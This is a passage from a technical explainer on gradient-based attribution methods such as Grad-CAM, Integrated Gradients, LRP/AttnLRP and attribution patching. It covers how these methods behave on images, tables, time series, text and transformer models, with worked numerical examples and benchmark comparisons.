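*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features so strongly correlated that one model can rely mainly on feature A while an equally accurate one relies mainly on feature B. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong for one of them, unless it leaves A and B unranked.

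Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the effect of changing a feature more directly, by changing it many times and running the model. This works if there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Ten pixels that vary together, such as a watermark, would require roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Heatmaps are still useful for choosing which region to test. If several maps mark the same patch, a user can replace it with several plausible alternatives and see whether the prediction changes.

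## Why were so many methods built for images, and what changes with tables, time series and text?

Few attribution methods require an image. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ come closest, because they need a layer of feature maps in which each cell corresponds to a position in the input. Most of the others need only numerical features and a suitable model.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Feature maps laid out like the input, and gradients back to that layer |
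| Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet | A network with ReLUs |
| Saliency map, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (IG) | A differentiable model with numerical inputs |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | Access to every layer, and a rule for each kind of operation |
| Kernel SHAP | The model's outputs, and a way to fill in missing features |

Time series, like images, have a layout. A convolutional network that slides its detectors along a heart recording has feature maps arranged in time, so Grad-CAM could highlight a particular heartbeat. The columns of a table, however, have no natural order. Swapping "age" and "income" doesn't change the table's meaning, so a highlighted region that spread from one column to its neighbour would mean nothing.

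### Why photographs came first

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) credits the gradient method to a 2010 paper on explaining the decisions of classifiers in general, not just image classifiers. But convolutional networks soon became the most prominent success of deep learning, and researchers wanted to know how they worked. *Explainable GeoAI* (Hsu and Li, 2023) reports that the first attempts displayed the networks' filters and feature maps, which were hard to relate to meaningful concepts. A heatmap over the original photograph was much easier to read.

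ImageNet also made the research convenient. Researchers could all use the same photographs and classes, and could download networks already trained on them. Many of the photographs came with boxes around the objects, which researchers could use to roughly check heatmaps, but a loan application has no equivalent of these boxes.

Anyone can look at a heatmap over an image and decide whether it makes sense, which probably helped these methods spread. Ancona and colleagues warn that this biases the evaluation, because people favour maps that match their expectations over maps that may better reflect the network. Most people have no such expectations for a recording from 50 sensors, so Ismail and colleagues had to build data where the important inputs were known.

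### Tables

All the pixels in a photograph use the same scale, but a table may have one column in dollars and another in years. Suppose a model scores loan applicants with

$$S = 0.00002 \times \text{income in dollars} + 0.03 \times \text{age in years}.$$

An applicant earns $50,000 and is 40 years old. The table shows the gradients and Gradient × Input for three ways of writing the same data. For the last row, we subtract the average from each value and divide by the standard deviation. The average income is $40,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the average age is 35 with a standard deviation of 10.

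| Units | Gradient: income | Gradient: age | Gradient × Input: income | Gradient × Input: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars and years | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Tens of thousands of dollars, and years | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Both columns standardised | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Changing the unit of income multiplies its gradient by 10,000 and moves income from second place to first. Gradient × Input stays the same because the income value becomes 10,000 times smaller. The two factors also cancel in a nonlinear network, as long as the network still computes the same function of the applicant's real income. (A network trained again on the rescaled column may learn a different function.)

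Standardising does change Gradient × Input, because zero now stands for the average applicant instead of one whose income and age are both zero. Income then ranks above age. Most neural networks for tables use standardised columns, so a "zero baseline" in a paper about tables often means the average person.

Categories create a different problem, because programs usually turn a column such as marital status into several columns of zeros and ones, with a 1 for the category that applies. The gradient for "married" then measures the effect of a small change in that column, even though an applicant is either married or not. With a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input and IG assign zero attribution to the categories that don't apply, and the baseline applicant has no marital status. Using a real person as the baseline avoids this, provided the method replaces all the marital status columns together.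 Decision trees, which are popular for tables, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods don't work on them.

SHAP can handle tree models and categorical features, but its values depend on the background data. In the loan model, income contributes 0.2 relative to the average applicant. If the background data contain only successful applicants, with an average income of $60,000, income contributes −0.2. Both numbers are correct, and a rejected applicant would probably find the second more useful. When columns are correlated, the analyst must also choose between the marginal and conditional values described earlier.

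*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared SHAP, IG, Gradient × Input, LIME and a new method on three artificial tables with known answers. The new method is a variant of Gradient × Input that first filters the gradient to keep the directions that matter most across the data. On real data, all five methods performed similarly and none was consistently the best. They may still have ranked different columns highly, since two methods can make the same number of mistakes on different columns.

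What counts as a known answer also varies. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a network on a table with three columns, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_1\right) + 0.25 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_2\right) + 0.125 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

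One test tries to find a column's true importance by lowering its value by one step and recording how the network's output changes. The altered rows stay similar to the training data, which avoids a common objection to removal tests. But such a small step measures the output's sensitivity to the column, which can differ from the column's contribution. At $x_1 = 1$, the first term contributes 0.5 towards the threshold of 0.6, although its slope there is zero. IG and SHAP measure contributions, so they can fail this test even when their scores are correct.

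For images, the same study measures contribution by removing a whole part, such as the beak or the wings, from silhouettes of artificial birds. A method could therefore do better on images than on tables, or the reverse, only because the definition of importance differs between the two.

### Time series

A recording from many sensors is a grid of numbers, with one row per sensor and one column per moment. It looks like an image, but neighbouring rows may be unrelated. Ismail and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find the important cells in such a grid.

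They created 70 artificial datasets by combining ten designs with seven ways of generating the background signal. Each example had 50 features and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. In most datasets, they added a constant to a block of values for one class and subtracted it for the other. The block could be large or small, and stay in one place or move. They trained recurrent networks, transformers and a temporal convolutional network, which slides its detectors along the time axis. They reported results for models with more than 95 percent accuracy.

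The study compared ten attribution methods against random scores. The methods included the gradient, IG, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and several that alter the input. To check which values a model needed, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring ones with new random values from the process that generated the background. They also measured precision, the share of highlighted values that carried the signal, and recall, the share of the signal that the map highlighted.

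Most methods found the right time steps but not the right features. If one feature mattered at a time step, nearly all 50 features at that step got high scores. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did, and in many cases the attributions were hardly better than random. Several methods may therefore highlight the same time step and all be wrong about which feature mattered.

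When Ismail and colleagues treated the same data as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network, the maps highlighted the informative cells much better. The maps were also clearer when they rearranged the grid into one long series with a single feature. They conclude that the problem arises when time and features are both present, but don't know the exact mechanism. One possible cause is that a temporal network mixes all the features at each time step in its first layer, while an image network keeps the rows separate for longer. They do not recommend treating every series as an image, since this often makes the model less accurate.

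Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and features separately. It first blanks out each time step and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the time steps that matter, it then blanks out each feature and measures the change again. A cell's final score is the product of its time score and its feature score. The table shows the combined measure of precision and recall for the temporal convolutional network.

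| Method | Signal in a fixed central block | Signal in a moving block |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

The rescaled gradient did best on both datasets, although the datasets suit it. The algorithm as printed blanks out each feature over the entire series, so each value in the map is a number for the time step multiplied by a number for the feature. Such a map can describe a rectangular block perfectly. But if feature A mattered only at step 10 and feature B only at step 30, the map would also mark A at step 30 and B at step 10.

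*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) argues that later studies of time series underestimated integrated gradients (IG) because they used a common test that removes all the highest-scoring points at once and records the change in the prediction. Suppose removing one point lowers the probability by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Removing both changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks them first scores 0. A worse map that picks two points that each change the probability by 0.1 in the same direction scores 0.2.

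Jang and colleagues instead remove the points one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, which gives the first map a score of 0.6. They applied both kinds of test to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are recent methods designed for time series.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10 percent of points (lower is better) | Sum of changes over 50 points (higher is better) |
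|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| IG, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| IG, ranked with signs | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

IG with absolute values looks worse than Extrmask by the first measure and much better by the second. Keeping the signs makes IG the best method in the first column, because the points it removes then all push in the same direction. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could inflate the new measure's score by choosing an order that alternates between positive and negative points.

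They also think that a zero baseline suits time series poorly. Along IG's path the whole series shrinks towards zero at the same rate, so a sudden rise keeps its shape, and the gradients never show what happens if that pattern breaks. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data. TIMING keeps random segments at their original values while the rest shrink. It scores 0.366 against IG's 0.342, with a reported uncertainty of 0.021 for each, so this result alone is weak evidence that the change helps.

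Methods can agree closely about which channels of a time series matter across a dataset, but averaging can hide disagreements about when a signal mattered. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a network that analyses sleep recordings. Over the whole dataset, the two methods ranked the input channels very similarly and agreed on the top three. For individual recordings, they agreed less about the pulse channel, even though it was important overall.

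The benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also includes time series, made by tracing each bird's outline and recording the outline's distance from the centre. The researchers tested only gradient-free methods on these series, so the results don't show how well IG or DeepLIFT works there.

### Text: many gradients for each word

A network can't compute a gradient with respect to a word, because a word can't change by a small amount. It replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a word vector, a list of often several hundred numbers adjusted during training. The backward pass gives one gradient for each of these numbers. To colour the word in a heatmap, a program has to combine these gradients into a single score.

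There are three common ways to do this. The norm is the length of the gradient vector, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean is the plain average of the entries. The dot product multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of the word vector and adds up the results, which is Gradient × Input summed over the word. They can easily disagree, as in this example with vectors of two numbers:

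| Word | Word vector | Gradient | Norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (1, 2) | (4, −2) | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "good" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |

The norm ranks "not" first, the dot product ranks "good" first, and the mean gives a tie. The norm measures sensitivity, while the dot product estimates the word's contribution relative to a vector of zeros. The mean is harder to justify because positive and negative entries cancel and individual entries have no natural meaning.

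Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give a real example from a film review in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. For the same network and sentence, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the norm, the lowest from Gradient × Input and LIME, and a middle score from IG. A developer who suspected that the network was relying on actors' names would learn little from comparing the four.

### No neutral word

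IG needs a baseline for every word, but every word carries some meaning, so none is neutral. Researchers have used a vector of zeros, the average word vector, and the network's special entries for padding, unknown words or hidden words. Sarpong and Commey also mention a paraphrase of the sentence, which would keep the meaning and show the effect of the wording.

None of these is clearly neutral. A vector of zeros usually matches no word that the network saw in training. The entry for a hidden word still marks a place where a word belongs, so "the film was" followed by a hidden word still suggests an opinion. Deleting the word moves the others closer together and can reverse the meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". Even with a sensible baseline, the points along IG's path lie between word vectors and don't correspond to any text.

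### Planted shortcut words

Bastings and colleagues tested these choices by planting words that gave away the answer. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added artificial examples, equal to 20 percent of the original data, that contained new words. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single word.** One special word means label 0 and another means label 1.
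- **Word in context.** The special word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Two special words appear together, and their order determines the label.

They trained an LSTM and BERT, a transformer for text, on the mixed data. Both networks were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new examples with shortcuts, while networks trained only on the original data were right half the time. The networks trained on the mixed data must therefore have used the planted words. A method's precision is the share of planted words among its one or two highest-ranked words, with the number depending on the shortcut. The table averages the published results over the nine combinations of data and shortcut.

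| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × Input (dot product) | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| IG, unknown word (LSTM) or hidden word (BERT) as baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The norm was almost perfect on BERT, although it was one of the simplest methods and some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. On the LSTM it was near 0.5 for most two-word shortcuts, which usually means it found only one of the two words. Gradient × Input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for words in context in the longer film reviews, which a test with only the simplest shortcut would not have shown.

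On BERT, Gradient × Input and IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision in all nine combinations. More than half of the words they picked were wrong. Their identical precision is probably another case of forced agreement. BERT rescales its word vectors to a standard size before the first main layer. If all the vectors shrink by the same factor, the rescaling undoes the shrinkage, and the network's output doesn't change until they reach zero. The gradients along IG's path then differ only in size, so IG ranks the words in the same order as Gradient × Input.

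Each result comes from a single trained network, and the shortcuts are easier than many that occur in practice. Bastings and colleagues suggest testing a method on the kind of shortcut and network that a developer cares about. In a separate study at about the same time, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found planted single words in film reviews only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the use of the mean, but that can explain only part of it, because their own test of the mean on the same kind of data had a precision of about 0.4.

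### Is agreement higher or lower outside images?

Across studies that measured several data types, no one type consistently produced more agreement between methods. In the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed strongly on image regions, but on news sentences Kernel SHAP's rank correlations with other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4. The gradient methods showed the opposite pattern, with high correlations for words and almost none for pixels.

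How much the methods disagree depends on the model as well as the number of features. On both tables Krishna and colleagues used, the methods disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression, which is close to linear.

Ancona and colleagues tested two networks on the same film reviews. DeepLIFT and IG matched on the shallow network but not on the LSTM, so the difference came from the network rather than the data.

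## How are gradient attributions applied to transformers and language models?

BERT, the text network in which several methods failed to find planted words, is a transformer. Transformers now dominate language modelling and are common in image recognition, but most attribution methods predate them and were designed for convolutional networks.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In text, the tokens are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and turns each patch into a token. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The original ViT also adds a class token and computes the class scores from it.

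The tokens exchange information through attention. Each token computes a weight for every token in the sequence by multiplying two sets of activations, called queries and keys, and applying a softmax. It then multiplies a third set, the values, by these weights and adds up the results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) shows that the output of a single attention layer is therefore a sum with one term per token. After the first layer, every token contains information from the whole picture, so a token's term no longer measures the contribution of its own patch alone.

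A language model outputs a score for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and starts again. The user has to choose which score to explain. For "The capital of France is", the user could explain the score for "Paris", or the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "London", which cancels anything that raises both equally. Each generated token has its own attributions, so an answer of 50 tokens has 50 sets of them.

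### Why products and normalization cause trouble

A convolutional network multiplies activations by fixed weights, but attention multiplies activations by other activations, so Gradient × Input counts the same product twice. For example, suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8 to give an output of 4. The table shows three ways to divide this output.

| Rule | Attention weight | Value | Total |
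|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 8 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention weight held fixed | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last two rules both preserve the total. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the equal split is the Shapley value with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the same result here.

Normalization layers can make Gradient × Input attributions add up to zero instead of the output. These layers divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the activations leaves the output unchanged. For example, a simplified layer that divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, has a first output of 0.6. The gradients of that output are 0.128 and −0.096, so Gradient × Input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. Treating the divisor as a fixed 5 gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

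### AttnLRP step by step

AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with rules for these operations. It works backwards from the chosen score:

1. In linear layers, it uses the epsilon rule. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule instead, which gives positive weights extra influence and reduces speckle.
2. At a nonlinearity with one input and one output, it passes the relevance on unchanged.
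3. Where attention multiplies weights by values, each output is a sum of products. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the two factors.
4. At the softmax, it uses a linear approximation:

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and $R'_i$ is the relevance that arrived at that weight.

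5. It applies the rule from step 3 again to the product of queries and keys.
6. At normalization layers, it treats the divisor as fixed.

For step 3, suppose attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 multiply values of 4 and 8. The products are 3 and 2, which add up to an output of 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, the first weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and value get 1 each.

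*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, the form that Ancona and colleagues found for the epsilon rule. The procedure therefore needs only one backward pass. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass for each token, and Achtibat and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP requires too much computation to run on large language models.

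Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps by removing tokens or patches in order of attribution, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest. Their score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. CP-LRP, an earlier method, holds the attention weights fixed.

| Method | ViT-B/16, photographs | LLaMa 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMa 2 7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
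| IG | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On photographs, nearly all of the improvement over CP-LRP came from the gamma rule, and the new attention rules added little. The attention rules seem to matter more in language models, where both methods used the epsilon rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, so "LRP on a transformer" doesn't always mean that the rules were applied throughout the model.

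### What happened to the total?

The softmax rule doesn't preserve total relevance. If the inputs to the softmax are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A relevance of 1 on the first weight becomes 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 on the first input, and the second input gets 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.76 to a hidden bias, arguing that a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero.

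Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) regard this as a serious flaw. In their tests, AttnLRP kept only 29 percent of the relevance, while holding the attention weights fixed kept 82 percent, so their method, HiLRP, holds the weights fixed. As a result, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, and the map can no longer show why a token received so much attention.

HiLRP also covers newer image transformers such as Swin, which restricts attention to small windows and gradually merges neighbouring patches. HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types (linear maps, products, normalizations and rearrangements) and applies one rule to each type. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also avoids writing new rules for every architecture, by running LRP directly on the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass.

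When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five newer networks without adding rules, the pixel attributions summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the class score in Swin-B. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80 to 98 percent of the photographs, so a heatmap can look convincing even when its total is meaningless. HiLRP's attributions summed to between 13 and 77 percent of the class score in the same networks, which is still far from completeness.

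The choice of rule probably affects feature rankings more in some models than in others. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced the AttnLRP rule with another attention rule in one component of a model of how cells respond to interventions. The new rankings had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 with the originals.

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which the patch tokens can provide. For example, if there are 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, the program discards the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The first number from every patch token forms one feature map, the second forms another, and so on, for 768 maps in total. Grad-CAM then averages gradients and adds up the weighted maps as usual.

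The usual choice of layer doesn't work in the original ViT because the classifier reads only the class token after the last block. The final patch tokens have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) instead apply Grad-CAM to the normalized tokens that enter the last block, where the class token can still attend to them.

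Achtibat and colleagues use the name "Grad-CAM" for a different method, which multiplies the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. It scored poorly (0.27) in their test on photographs, but that is little evidence of how well the version that uses patch tokens performs.

### Comparisons on image transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven image transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its measures, the Pointing Game, is how often the highest-scoring pixel lies in a box around the object. A random pixel does so 61 percent of the time. A stricter measure is the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, which is 0.18 for a random map. Each table cell gives the Pointing Game result first and the share inside the outline second.

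| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.93, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97, 0.46 | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.92, 0.45 |
| Saliency map | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.66, 0.38 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad nearly always highlight the object. On EfficientViT-B2, SmoothGrad still does, but Grad-CAM highlights the corners and background instead, so the two methods no longer highlight the same region. Rankings of the methods also differed between networks, with an average pairwise correlation of only 0.35.

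The cause of Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is uncertain. The HiLRP paper attributes it to the lack of a final spatial feature map. But Nishankar and colleagues checked this in the benchmark and found one, a 7-by-7 grid the same size as Swin's. They suggest that EfficientViT's form of attention spreads information so evenly that the grid no longer shows where the object is.

Grad-CAM++ had a different problem on ViT-B/16, where its map could be very sensitive to tiny changes in the image. The change in the map was usually moderate, with a median sensitivity score of 2 over 100 photographs, but the worst score was 523. Near-zero denominators in the pixel weights do little harm in ReLU networks, because Grad-CAM++ leaves out the affected cells. Transformers lose this protection because their tokens can have negative activations.

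Nishankar and colleagues blame the instability of Grad-CAM++ on attention that connects all the tokens, because the method stayed stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2. But these two networks also end in average pooling and a linear layer, and the term that causes the instability is usually small in such networks. The last layers may therefore matter as much as the type of attention.

Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but it was barely better at finding the object than picking a random pixel (0.64). It doesn't use the class score, so it produces the same map for an image whether the class being explained is "cat" or "dog".

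The benchmark also correlated attributions with the effect of altering random sets of 224 pixels. All the correlations were close to zero, and the test couldn't distinguish the methods. The HiLRP paper says this is because modern transformers are robust, but the correlations were just as low for ResNet-50. The 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the photograph, which may be too little to change any of these networks' predictions much.

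Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per map on average, AttnLRP 57, IG 480, LIME about 1,500 and Occlusion 11,000. Smaller differences are unreliable, since SmoothGrad is listed at 21 milliseconds and the plain gradient at 32, although SmoothGrad averages many gradients and should take longer.

For three transformers, the HiLRP study compared maps with estimated Shapley values for regions of the photograph. On Swin-T, the rank correlations were 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for IG. On EfficientViT-B2, they were 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. These correlations don't show whether HiLRP and Grad-CAM agree with each other on Swin-T, because two rankings that each have a correlation of about 0.5 with a third can have a correlation with each other anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.

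### Comparisons on language models

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring token lies within the correct answer to a question about a passage. In Mixtral 8x7B, the top token was in the answer for 96 percent of questions with AttnLRP and 91 percent with a gradient-weighted version of Attention Rollout, so both methods must have placed it there for at least 87 percent of questions. They still differed in which other tokens they scored positively. The overlap between positively scored tokens and the answer was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for the other method.

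For Flan-T5-XL, another language model, the figures were 94 percent for AttnLRP and 10 percent for IG, so the two methods chose different top tokens for at least 84 percent of the questions. These models are several generations old.

More recent studies mostly compare how faithful the attributions are, and their results depend heavily on the test. *ICE* (2026) evaluated seven language models in six languages. For LFM2 on French text, gradient attributions scored 73.4 percent and attention weights scored 59.6 percent. For Qwen on German text, attention weights scored slightly higher, at 82.7 percent compared with 80.4 percent for gradient attributions. Results in every language changed with the operation used to alter the text.

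*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another source of unfairness. Some tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its attribution, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text. After adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount, the study still found clear differences. Some attributions pick out a small set of tokens sufficient for the prediction, others cover a broad range of evidence, and some are spread densely over the text without selecting much.

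Attribution is harder when a model reasons in steps, because a number in the prompt may affect the final answer only through a sum the model wrote earlier. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with CAGE, which links each generated token to the prompt and to earlier generated tokens, then combines the links. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11 percent on average. It did so with all five attribution methods used to compute the links.

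### Attribution patching

The same mathematics can score parts of the model instead of parts of the input. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the answer becomes "John". To find out which attention heads are responsible, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on one sentence, replace the output of a single head with its output from the other sentence, and measure how the score for the answer changes. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel.)

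The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so this takes 144 runs for each pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the head's original output, $a'$ is the replacement and $M$ is the score. This is Gradient × Input with a baseline, applied to an internal activation, and it fails in the same way when the slope of $M$ changes between $a$ and $a'$.

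Early results were discouraging. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient-based estimates with the effects measured by intervening on the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that the most obvious failure is saturation. The usual remedy is to apply IG between $a$ and $a'$. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead add a curvature term, which requires one extra backward pass. If the change is large, they repeat the calculation over several shorter steps.

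A simple example is $M(a) = a^3$, with $a$ changing from 1 to 2, so that the real effect is 7.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 |
| With curvature, one step | 6 |
| With curvature, two steps | 6.75 |
| IG, gradients at 1.5 and 2 | 9.38 |
| IG, gradients at 1.25 and 1.75 | 6.94 |

The two IG results differ only in where the gradient is evaluated. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends the second choice, the middle of each interval, because its error shrinks much faster as the number of points grows and it requires no extra computation. Comparisons with IG can therefore depend on which points the software uses.

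Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on several language models. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and in "facts" the model has to complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | IG, ten points |
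|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

On GPT-2, both multi-step corrections nearly eliminate the error. On Gemma-2-2B, they agree almost perfectly with each other, but both are wrong by about 41 percent. Without the real interventions for comparison, their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The error is odd because IG with enough points must give a single component's exact effect. Either the score changes too sharply between the points, or the estimates and the interventions don't measure quite the same change.

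Zhang and Wang say that IG takes too long to run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. But they ran the five-step correction on that model, and by their count the correction needs as many backward passes per head as IG with ten points.

The curvature can also flag estimates that are likely to be wrong. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold caught 89 percent of the components with errors above 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had such errors. In GPT-2, it flagged an attention head that ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

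Another option is to measure a few effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four of GPT-2's components accounted for 80 percent of the error in attribution patching. Because the errors are consistent from prompt to prompt, measurements on some prompts can help correct the estimates on others.

### Attribution graphs

A list of important heads doesn't show how they work together. Circuit tracing, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, represents a model's computation as a graph. The nodes are learned features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, along with the input tokens and the output. An edge shows how much one feature contributed directly to another on a particular prompt. (CAGE also produces "attribution graphs", but its nodes are tokens.)

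To calculate the edges, circuit tracing replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed. This makes the calculation between features linear, so Gradient × Input gives each edge exactly. Linearity is also why so many methods coincide at the last layer of some convolutional networks. Because attention is held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. It may also describe the approximation more accurately than it describes the original model, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

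### What real interventions add

Activation patching replaces activations with ones from a run on another real sentence, whereas the tests that check a heatmap remove pixels. The resulting combination of activations can still be unusual, but the measured change is a fact about the model, so an estimate of that change can be wrong.

Researchers can also test an interpretation by intervening on the model. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that contributed to the prediction "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". The neuron was most active on sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Most of this change may have come from the amplified neuron, so switching off the first neuron alone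 would have been a better test of its role in predicting "Arctic".

Even an exact intervention can miss a head's role. The measured effect depends on how the second sentence differs from the first, so swapping only the names won't reveal a head that responds to the word "shop". And if two heads can each do the same job, patching only one of them may leave the output unchanged.

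## Do attribution maps help the people who use them?

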